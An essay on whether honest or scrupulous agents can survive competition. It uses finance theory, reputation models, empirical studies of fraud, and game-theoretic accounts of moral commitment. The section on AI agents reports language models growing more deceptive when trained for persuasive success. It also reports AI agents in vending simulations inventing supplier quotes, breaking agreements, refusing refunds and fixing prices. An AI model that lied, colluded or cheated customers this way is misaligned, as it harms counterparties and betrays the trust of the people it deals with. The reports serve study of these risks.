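A trader's patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. Ann knows that it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is −0.051. Bob thinks it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, which lowers his index by 0.020, but he has a discount factor of 0.98, so his index is −0.041. Because Bob's index is higher, he survives while Ann's share falls towards zero, and in the long run market prices reflect his mistaken belief.

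These theorems are not directly about scruples, but some scruples have fairly clear counterparts in them. Someone who values living well in the present has a low discount factor. An investor who refuses to own a profitable company because it exploits its workers holds much the same portfolio as someone who underestimates its profits, and she would probably lose wealth over time in much the same way.

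The results depend heavily on their assumptions. In Blume and Easley's example of an incomplete market with a single asset, one buyer knows that the asset will double his money, while another wrongly believes that it will triple hers. Her optimism leads her to save more, and he has no way to bet against her. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods he has less than 2 per cent of the total. If they could trade claims on each outcome, he would survive and her share would fall towards zero. In economies that grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly each trader comes to value extra consumption less as they consume more.

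Firms are harder to analyse than investors. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that efficient firms which grow by reinvesting their earnings can lose out to inefficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between firms, and a firm that was profitable at the old prices may not be at the new ones. They also describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximize the expected value of dividends to their owners. Such a firm pays out so much that its reserve stays limited, and a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that keeps more money back can last indefinitely. So an owner who cares about keeping the firm going, as well as about dividends, is not necessarily at a disadvantage.

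Even where selection works, it can take a very long time. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. Yan found that these investors eventually lose out if everyone has the same preferences, but extremely slowly, and that slight differences in preferences, such as a little more patience, could reverse the outcome. Productivity gaps between firms in the same industry also last for years. A small net cost may therefore have little effect before the market changes for some other reason.

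### What stops the compounding

In the toy model, a continuing cost stops reducing an agent's share when growth ends, which limits the Eudaimonians' loss in Shulman's finite universe. But an agent can still lose its share after growth ends if it spends more than its income. In Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem, total resources never rise above a fixed limit, and impatient traders still vanish because they keep selling claims on the future to consume more now.

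Secure property doesn't slow an agent's loss of share. It can keep the relative decline from becoming the absolute decline that Bostrom described, but its security depends on the courts, and the owners of the other 99 per cent may decide how the courts work.

Defence may do more. Suppose that walls or distance triple a defender's strength, and that its rival gains strength through growth. A defender that gives up 10 per cent of its growth stays at least as strong in a defensive fight until the rival has grown about 59,000-fold. If it gives up 1 per cent, that threshold rises to more than 10^47-fold. A defender with half its rival's resources fights as if it had one and a half times the rival's resources, so decisive contests favour it even though it is smaller. When m is 20, its odds of holding out are better than 3,000 to 1.

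Agents can also settle into separate niches. A house can keep customers who will never buy from a known liar while its rival expands elsewhere. Even in a shared market, honesty may become more valuable as it becomes rarer. Suppose honesty costs a house 2 per cent of its income and brings in 4 per cent multiplied by the dishonest houses' share of the trade. Honest houses then grow faster than dishonest ones when they have less than half the trade and slower when they have more, so their share settles at half.

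Chance can hide a small cost for centuries. Suppose random events move the gap between two firms by about 10 per cent in a typical year, in either direction. The effect of luck grows with the square root of time, while the effect of the cost grows in proportion to time. With a return of 5 per cent and a net cost of 2 per cent of income, the cost moves the gap by only 0.1 per cent a year, and would take 10,000 years to match the effect of luck. But luck averages out across many firms. Among 100 independent pairs, the cost would match the effect of luck on the average gap after about a century. Someone watching two firms would therefore learn almost nothing about whether honesty pays, even if honesty had a large effect on the trade as a whole.

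Luck can't maintain a disadvantaged group's share forever, either. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could do well as a group because a lucky few would grow fast enough to raise the group's total. Blume and Easley replied that this works only if we first assume an infinite number of traders and then let time pass. In a group of any fixed size, the group's share eventually shrinks to nothing if every member's share does.

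### Whether values and competition will come apart

Some people expect competition to stop shaping values once agents have enough foresight and self-control to follow an accumulate-first strategy, because their values would then no longer affect how well they compete.

People who expect competition to continue reply that deferring values also has a cost, because the agent has to keep checking that its successors, copies and colonies still hold them. Even a deferrable value may therefore have a continuing cost.

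This reply is partly right, but agents that skip the checks lose some of their holdings to successors with different values. Suppose careless agents grow at 5 per cent a year and lose 0.5 per cent of their holdings each year in this way. Careful agents lose nothing, but checks reduce their growth by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent. Holdings that serve the original values then grow at 4.5 per cent in both cases. Checking is worthwhile whenever it slows growth by less than drift would. Competition would therefore favour some care, though perhaps well short of perfect care.

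An agent with non-deferrable values can lose share even if it copies those values perfectly to its successors. If every successor of an honest house stays honest, each also inherits the competitive disadvantage of honesty. Every agent's values could therefore stay fixed while the mix of values in the world kept shifting towards those that carry less of a disadvantage. Stable minds alone will not stop this shift as long as growth continues and honesty remains a net disadvantage.

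In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future, and that it is hard to see what else could. Suppose each has an even chance of preventing it if the ones before it have failed. Then there is a one in eight chance that all three fail, and an evolutionary future is at least that likely if it is inevitable without them.

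The modern world may make competition look weaker than it is. Assadi notes that technology now changes so fast that the practices best suited to one stage rarely have time to spread before the next begins. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to act. But he also suggests that advanced AI could preserve a civilization's values, because an AI need not age and could return to an earlier state if its goals drifted.

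The toy model also assumes that a practice spreads only as fast as the firms that follow it gain capital. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct the changes, when traits pass between contemporaries instead of from parent to offspring, or when success is largely accidental. All three happen in trade. An honest firm can copy its rival's lies long before it has lost much capital, and a dishonest firm can copy a popular guarantee. Honesty could therefore disappear from a trade, or take it over, much faster than G^(−x) suggests.

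Boudry and Friederich compare the development of AI to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders often choose docile animals, and people who choose AI systems may likewise prefer obedient and unaggressive ones, so even intense market competition need not produce selfish machines. They accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous. The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that buyers want the traits everyone else needs. A firm choosing an AI agent to negotiate for it will want the agent to be honest with the firm, but may be happy for it to lie to the other side.

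## Honesty as an asset and as a handicap

A trading house that refuses to lie gives up some profitable deals, but its customers may trust it more. Whether that trust makes up for the lost profit depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered, how much trust is worth and how much the house cares about the future. A simple model of reputation combines these three factors in one inequality.

Suppose a lie would gain the house g today. As long as customers trust it, the house earns an extra v each year, starting next year. Customers find out about the lie with probability q, and if they do, they never trust the house again. The house values money a year from now at δ times the same sum today, where δ is the discount factor and lies between 0 and 1. Next year's trust is then worth δv today, the following year's is worth δ²v, and the whole series adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). The lie puts that sum at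 risk with probability q, so honesty pays in money when

qvδ/(1 − δ) > g

For example, suppose a lie gains the house 100, trust is worth 20 a year, and δ is 0.95. All future trust is then worth 380. If customers discover half of all lies, a lie costs the house an average of 190 in lost trust, so telling the truth leaves it 90 better off. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Situation | Expected loss from lying | Gain from lying | Advantage of honesty |
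|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| Customers discover one lie in ten | 38 | 100 | −62 |
| The house cares less about the future (δ = 0.8) | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| The lie would win a contract worth 500 | 190 | 500 | −310 |

In the starting case, honesty becomes a handicap if the chance of discovery falls below 26 per cent or δ falls below 0.91. When the prize is 500, honesty is a handicap even if discovery is certain, because all the trust the house could lose is worth only 380.

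The discount factor also covers the chance that the house will close before it can benefit from its reputation. If it has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and the expected loss falls from 190 to 59. Honesty can therefore turn from an asset into a handicap when a firm gets into financial trouble, even if its customers are as watchful as before.

The model leaves out fines, such as those for bribery, which would add to the expected loss, and it assumes that lost trust never returns. If the same chance to lie comes up every year and the house plans to lie until someone catches it, the condition for honesty to pay is the same as when the chance comes only once.

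A house that tells the truth only when the inequality favours honesty would be honest in the first row of the table and lie in the other three, so it doesn't hold honesty as a side constraint. The competitive cost of honesty depends on what the rival does instead. Against a rival that lies at every opportunity, a scrupulous house does better in the first row. Against a rival that calculates correctly, it does no better in the first row and worse in the others, unless customers can tell that it would stay honest even when lying pays. The calculating rival can also miscalculate. If it thinks customers discover one lie in five when they discover half, it will tell the lie in the first row and lose 90 on average.

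### What a good name is worth

The value of trust is hard to measure because sellers with good reputations often have better goods and describe them better. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one experienced dealer sell under several names. He put together matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, through his usual account, which had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings, and the other through one of seven new accounts that started with none. He gave all the buyers the same service.

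Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new ones 56 per cent. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established account, or a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a discount of 1 per cent to a premium of about 19 per cent. Some of the premium may have come from old customers, since 17 per cent of the established account's bidders had rated it before the experiment.

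If the premium is real, it could easily be enough to deter fraud. A seller who takes a buyer's money and sends nothing gains about as much as the premium brings in over 13 later sales, and this dealer typically listed dozens of items a week. But he might have kept the premium after a single fraud. In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings, complaining that an item was not as described or was in worse condition than advertised. These accounts sold 14 of 35 lots, while matching accounts with clean records sold 16, and the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay.

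Thirty-five pairs are too few to detect a small effect, but Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers had not seen the complaints. The listing page showed only a net score, and buyers had to click through to see what was behind it. In the inequality, then, q has to be the chance that future customers, not just the victim, learn of a lie and change what they do as a result.

The dealer was equally honest under all eight names, so the experiment measured the value of a long visible record, which an honest newcomer doesn't have. Newcomers bear the cost of honesty from their first sale but may have to wait for the reward.

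A firm can also easily claim to be honest. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found in *The Value of Corporate Culture* that about 70 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 advertised integrity or a closely related value on their websites. These companies had more satisfied customers, but they were no more profitable than the others, and investors did not value them more highly.

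Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. Guiso and colleagues used surveys from 679 companies in which employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Among the listed companies, those rated one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average firm and a fairly good one, tended to have a ratio of market value to assets 0.19 standard deviations higher. Contented employees may give their employer high marks for everything, so the study adjusts this figure for their answers to a question about physical safety at work. The figure rises to 0.47 with an adjustment for whether employees felt they could be themselves. The link with profitability was statistically significant only with the second adjustment.

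*The value of corporate culture* (2015), the published version, keeps the main conclusions but does not claim to show that integrity causes success. Prosperous firms find it easier to keep their promises to staff, and managers who are honest with their staff may still deceive customers. The contrast with what firms say on their websites is more telling, because any market value that trust has should attach to things a dishonest firm can't copy by editing a web page.

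Firms can lose a great deal when a deception comes to light. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. On average, a firm lost 38 per cent of its market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 9 per cent of it reflected expected fines and legal settlements. They attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the firm on worse terms.

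For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other losses, so it may include other damage, such as the disruption of replacing managers. But the loss was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts (promises that are hard to enforce in court), as one would expect if the firms had lost trust.

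### Lies that stay hidden

Every firm in that study had been caught. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many fraudulent firms are not caught. About a fifth of large listed American firms were Andersen clients in 2001, when a scandal broke at one of them, the energy company Enron. The others had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also searched these firms for the next scandal.

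Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the collapse and came to light afterwards. Suppose that fraud emerged at 3 per cent of former Andersen clients but at only 1 per cent of other firms. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny would be catching at most a third of frauds, because even the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients must have missed some. Their estimates of the share of frauds caught ranged from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on the kind of misconduct. They preferred a figure of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent, and concluded that about 10 per cent of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year.

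"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since firms settle these cases before a verdict. The method would also underestimate detection if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though earlier studies found no sign that Andersen was a laxer auditor than its competitors.

A one-in-three chance of getting caught reduces the expected extra loss, as measured by Karpoff and colleagues, from $3.08 to about $1.02 for each dollar of inflated share value. Someone who sold shares at the inflated price before the truth came out would roughly break even if they had to pay that penalty themselves. But they usually don't, because most of it falls on whoever still owns the shares.

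Even hidden fraud seems to hurt the firm. Dyck and colleagues drew on earlier estimates that a fraud costs a firm about 25 per cent of its equity value if it is discovered and 11 per cent if it stays hidden. On these figures, fraud makes the average firm poorer, and it persists because managers who own little of the stock can take the gains and leave most of the losses to shareholders. An honest firm would then have an advantage over a dishonest one, though an honest manager may lose a promotion to a colleague who inflates his results.

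In 2020 the political scientists Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego published evidence that honesty might hurt Spanish mayors' chances of reelection. Mayors who took part in a survey could receive a personalized report of the results only if they tossed a coin and reported heads. Nobody else saw the coin, so a mayor who wanted the report could safely lie. Among 758 mayors, those who reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to win another term.

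Part of this gap reflects who chose to stand again. Among the 627 mayors who ran for re-election, it shrinks to 6 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The coin toss is also a rough measure of honesty. Half of honest mayors get heads, so the group that reported heads includes truth-tellers as well as liars, which would hide some of any real difference between them. These data give little reason to think that lying wins elections, but they can't rule it out. A mayor who lies to get a report may also behave quite differently with voters, who might discover the lie.

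### AI agents that persuade and trade

Researchers can reward AI models directly for success and then check whether deception has increased. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and twenty simulated people, played by another AI model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained each writing model on its winning versions and, in one variant, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

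The table gives results for that variant. An untrained copy would win 50 per cent of contests against itself. A separate AI model judged which messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
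| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose with success most clearly in Qwen's posts. For example, a news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, but a trained model's post said 80. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent rise is about three extra false pitches in roughly a thousand. When El and Zou had the judging model check the untrained model's pitches a second time, its count of false pitches changed by more than that.

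Most of the extra wins can't have come from the extra falsehoods. Even if each additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained in sales. The same calculation gives at most 1.3 of 4.9 points for Llama's campaign statements and 3.1 of 7.5 for Qwen's posts. A seller who trained a model this way and threw out the false pitches would have kept nearly all of the advantage. The judging model may have missed milder exaggeration, though, so deception in a broader sense could account for more of the gains.

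El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. But nobody received a product, so a lie could not lose the seller future business. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description gave no material. In a real sale, a buyer who received something else could have returned it and left a bad review. El and Zou note that real users could penalize fabrications.

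The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people only demographic details such as age and income, instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose, by 18 per cent on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

Simulated businesses are closer to real trade, because an agent has to deal with suppliers and customers over a long period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* listing describes a test by Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In another version, several models compete with one another.

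The most dishonest competitor won a vending machine simulation in the summer of 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed by running machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

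An earlier contest had the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to bargain for lower prices and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers asked for. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded everyone and made more money, although it also joined price-fixing cartels.

Neither contest isolates the effect of honesty, because the models also differ in how well they plan, price and negotiate. A better test would run the same model many times in the same market and forbid it to lie in half of the runs. It would also have to separate honesty from gullibility, since a trader can refuse to lie and still check whether others are lying. Futurism reported that GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much and in one case paid before it had an order specification.

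The simulation's largest omission is a reputation that lasts beyond the run. The score is the balance at the end of one year, so customers' trust is worth nothing after the last day, and a supplier who catches a model inventing quotes can't warn the suppliers in the next run. The simulation also omits lawsuits from customers whom a model cheats out of refunds. Both omissions make lying look more profitable than it would be for a business that had to keep operating.

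Reputation could work differently for AI agents than for people. If thousands of firms used copies of the same model, suppliers who learned that it invented quotes might stop believing any of the copies. The total loss could be large, but the firm that gained from a lie would bear only a small part of it. The company that made the model would therefore have a stronger reason than most of these firms to keep it honest.

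### Where honesty pays

A village grocer who sells short weight can lose most of her customers if one of them owns a scale. A used-car seller who moves to a new town every month has almost no repeat customers to lose. Both may refuse to cheat for the same reason, but refusing probably makes the grocer money and costs the car seller money.

Repeat business helps an honest seller only if customers can find out about lies and switch sellers. A grocer could cheat safely if nobody had a scale, or if hers were the only shop within a day's walk. The person who decides whether to lie must also bear enough of the loss, which a manager about to sell his shares does not. Even with loyal customers, honesty is less profitable when a single lie could gain more than all the future business it puts at risk. Honest agents have the hardest time competing when such a lie is available and their rivals can tell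 which lies are safe.

Honest traders can sometimes change the conditions they trade under. In the first table, raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two turns a handicap of 62 into an advantage of 90, so a trader who never lies has a financial interest in inspections, public records and customer reviews. How a market displays this information also matters. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of a seller's ratings that were positive, alongside the net score. Resnick and colleagues cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

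## Moral dispositions as binding commitments

A trading house profits from a reputation for honesty only if it has future business to lose. Honesty itself can also be profitable in a deal between strangers who will never meet again, provided one side can tell whether the other is honest.

Suppose a backer can put 100 into a voyage, and the trading house that runs it will turn the 100 into 300. The house promises to return 150, but no court will enforce the promise and nobody else will ever hear of the deal. If the house keeps its word, the backer gains 50 and the house earns 150. If it breaks its word, it keeps all 300. A backer who sees that the house will do whatever pays best when the ship comes in won't invest, and the house earns nothing. If he sees that the house can't bring itself to cheat, he invests and the house earns 150, even though it could gain another 150 by cheating once the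 ship is in.

Being willing to refuse money can pay in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1, because 1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her 1. If he knows that her pride makes her refuse anything below 40, he offers 40, and she ends up 39 richer without having to refuse an offer.

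A disposition to refuse low offers gets a responder a better offer than others get only if the proposer can see that she has it. If he can't tell responders apart, offering 40 leaves him with 60 for certain, while offering 1 leaves him with 99 if the responder accepts. He will offer 40 only if more than about 39 per cent of responders would refuse the 1. If fewer would refuse, he offers everyone 1, and the refusers get nothing. If more would, everyone gets 40, including the people who would have accepted 1.

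### Constrained maximization

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, David Gauthier (1983) argued that an egoist makes the most of his opportunities but finds worse ones than a cooperator does. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, he called the cooperator's rule constrained maximization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), a straightforward maximizer always picks the action that serves her best at that moment. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs and she gains when everyone takes part. Otherwise she acts like a straightforward maximizer.

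The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people have exchanged promises, and each can keep or break hers. If both keep them, each gets 2. If both break them, each gets 1. If only one breaks hers, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, breaking the promise brings in 1 more, so two straightforward maximizers end up with 1 each. When the two can read each other's dispositions, the payoffs to the first person become:

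| First person | Second is a constrained maximizer | Second is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 1 | 1 |

The straightforward maximizer never gets the payoff of 3, because a constrained maximizer recognizes her and breaks the promise too. Being constrained is therefore never worse and sometimes better. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) describes this advantage as a gain in the agent's opportunities to choose rather than in the choices she makes. The argument doesn't depend on repeated interaction. Gauthier applied it to someone who faces such a dilemma only once in her life, and McClennen notes that a constrained maximizer would cooperate with another even in the last round of a series, when a straightforward one would not.

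A constrained maximizer is less scrupulous than the trading house that refuses to lie, because she is willing to cheat people who cheat. The house won't cheat even them, though it can refuse to deal with them.

One objection is that a person would do better still by only pretending to be a cooperator. Gauthier accepted that pretending might sometimes be the best policy but denied that it always would be, because other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, added that trustworthiness helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her promise in secret.

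Parfit also denied that acting on a disposition is rational just because having it is useful. In a case he borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but burning his own manuscripts while drugged is not. This seems right, but it matters little for competition, because the honest house got the backer's money whether or not keeping the promise was rational. Parfit's point about timing is more damaging, because an agent that could switch off its honesty after signing would earn 300 from the voyage.

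### Emotions that make promises credible

Most people can't switch off their consciences at will, and the economist Robert Frank thought this was a large part of what a conscience is for. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observed that a blush can betray a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*.

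Another of Schelling's cases shows a problem that emotions might solve. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that she will identify him to the police. She would gladly promise not to, but they both know that she would gain nothing by keeping the promise once she was free. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts, Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could ruin the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, but a victim who would plainly be tormented by breaking her word might persuade him without a confession.

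Guilt can be modeled as a reduction in payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose one person acts first and has already kept her promise. The second would gain 1 by breaking hers, so she keeps it if guilt would lower her payoff by more than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the first person needs no conscience if she knows about the second person's guilt, because keeping her promise is then the profitable choice.

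Anger can work the same way. In an example from Frank's 1988 book, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and a thief knows that going to court over it would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. A calculating owner would let the theft go, so the thief can safely steal from him. An owner with a temper would sue anyway, and a thief who can see that temper leaves the briefcase alone.

### Which preferences survive

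Such feelings might spread if they bring in money or offspring. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari gave economists a way to study this, in which preferences determine what people choose but only material payoffs determine which preferences spread. They showed that a preference for reciprocity can outcompete pure payoff maximization when other players can see it. For example, the responder who turns down less than 40 ends up with more money than one who tries to maximize it.

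Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel found in 2007 that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals away from her true payoff, some amount of distortion benefits her because of how her opponents respond. Selection that rewards higher payoffs therefore doesn't leave a population of payoff maximizers. This is encouraging for agents with values other than winning, but the theorem applies equally to spite, vanity and bloodlust.

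Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, also in 2007, examined how stable outcomes depend on whether players can observe each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other behavior would earn players more if everyone adopted it. A population of cheats isn't stable, because a few newcomers who cooperate only with one another can earn 2 among themselves and 1 against the cheats, and so spread. If players can't observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone breaks their promises.

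The conclusions for these two extremes also hold roughly when visibility is almost perfect or almost absent, with one exception that favours cooperators. Even a very small chance of seeing another player's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable, so a society of cheats may be open to invasion by cooperators who only occasionally recognize one another.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that partly moral preferences can survive even when nobody can see them, if like tends to meet like. The agents in their model care partly about their own payoff and partly about what they would get if everyone acted as they do:

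u = (1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (payoff if the partner did the same)

An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone did the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner keeps her promise, keeping the agent's own promise is worth 2 and breaking it is worth 3(1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ. Keeping it is therefore better when κ is above one half, and the threshold is the same if the partner breaks her promise.

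Alger and Weibull showed that selection favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, which is roughly the chance that a newcomer with rare preferences meets someone who shares them. If partners meet at random, the index is 0 and selection favours selfishness. If people mostly deal with relatives, neighbours or others who learned the same habits, the index can be well above 0. In this game promises survive only if the index exceeds one half, which is unlikely in a market where strangers trade with whoever offers the best price.

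### Whether people can recognize a cheat

The main question is therefore whether people can see one another's moral dispositions. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this by putting 99 students into groups of three and letting them talk for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma for a few dollars, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. After talking, they predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance.

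Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined that experiment with five later ones, three of them their own. They left out players who openly said they would defect, whom everyone had predicted correctly. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the six experiments found no ability to tell cooperators from defectors. The effect is small. If 70 per cent of defectors were predicted to cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that 84 per cent of cooperators were too.

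These figures can go into the backer's problem. If enough houses are honest for backers to lend to anyone who passes inspection, the two kinds of house can expect to earn:

| Share of houses that pass inspection | Honest house | Dishonest house |
|---|---|---|
| All honest ones, no dishonest ones | 150 | 0 |
| 90 per cent of honest ones, 30 per cent of dishonest ones | 135 | 90 |
| 84 per cent of honest ones, 70 per cent of dishonest ones | 126 | 210 |

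At the accuracy measured in the laboratory, dishonesty is much more profitable. An honest house passes inspection only 1.2 times as often as a dishonest one, so honesty is worthwhile financially only where cheating would raise the house's takings by less than about 20 per cent. But that accuracy was measured after half an hour among strangers, and a backer who has known a merchant for years may judge far more accurately.

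People seem to be worse at predicting who will cooperate when no deal is in prospect. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes before surprising them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students cooperated in about two-thirds of their choices. They earned a dollar for each correct guess about what the others would do, but guessed no better than chance. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which an earlier study had linked to stinginess, did not predict their choices. Manson and colleagues suggest that when players can make promises beforehand, as in Frank's experiment, they may be detecting a lie about the game rather than a lasting disposition. Detecting such a lie would be enough for a backer.

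Cheats also have good reason to practise seeming trustworthy. The harder a signal is to fake, the greater the reward for the first cheat who learns to fake it easily, and the likely result is an arms race between deceivers and sceptics. The deceivers may sometimes be ahead. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, players could choose their partners, and they were more likely to reject people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect.

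Partners may also judge someone by what they say about right and wrong. In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett asked people about characters who had to decide whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. People thought the characters who refused were more trustworthy, and entrusted more money to them. In 2021 Everett and a large team found a similar pattern among almost 24,000 people in 22 countries, who had less trust in leaders who endorsed sacrificing some people to save more during the COVID-19 pandemic.

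That trust may be misplaced. In a 2018 study by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, people again expected those who rejected the sacrifice to be more trustworthy and more generous with strangers, but in games played for money they were neither. If that result holds, people trust whoever voices the rule, and a calculating agent can voice it without giving anything up.

In a 2016 experiment by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, players could pay to help someone, either checking the price first or agreeing without looking. Players who helped without looking won more trust in the next game and returned more money. Not looking is an informative signal because a person who never looks will sometimes pay far too much. But people also looked less often when others could see whether they had looked, so at least some of them were trying to make a good impression. A trader who asks what a promise will cost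 before keeping it may lose trust even if she always keeps it.

### Threats, and caring what happens to the other side

A ruthless agent can also gain from binding itself. In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island and neither can hide anything from the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who will carry out any threat he makes, and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer. One day the first man absent-mindedly threatens to set off the bomb unless the second gives him a coconut. The second ignores him, so the first sets off the bomb and both die.

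In the ultimatum game, a responder who has bound herself to refuse less than 40 does well against a flexible proposer, and a proposer who has visibly bound himself never to offer more than 5 does well against a flexible responder. If both are bound, neither gets anything, so each wants to bind first. A scrupulous agent can commit to refusing bad treatment as well as anyone, but she is at a disadvantage if the winning commitment is a threat to hurt bystanders, because she would be unwilling to carry it out.

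Concern for others can weaken a bargainer even if she has no rule against threats. Nurses who can't bear to leave their patients have a less credible strike threat than dockers, and a hospital that knows this can pay them less. Wei Dai, the critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, made a small game out of this difficulty. At most one of two players can win, and they value the outcomes differently:

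| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

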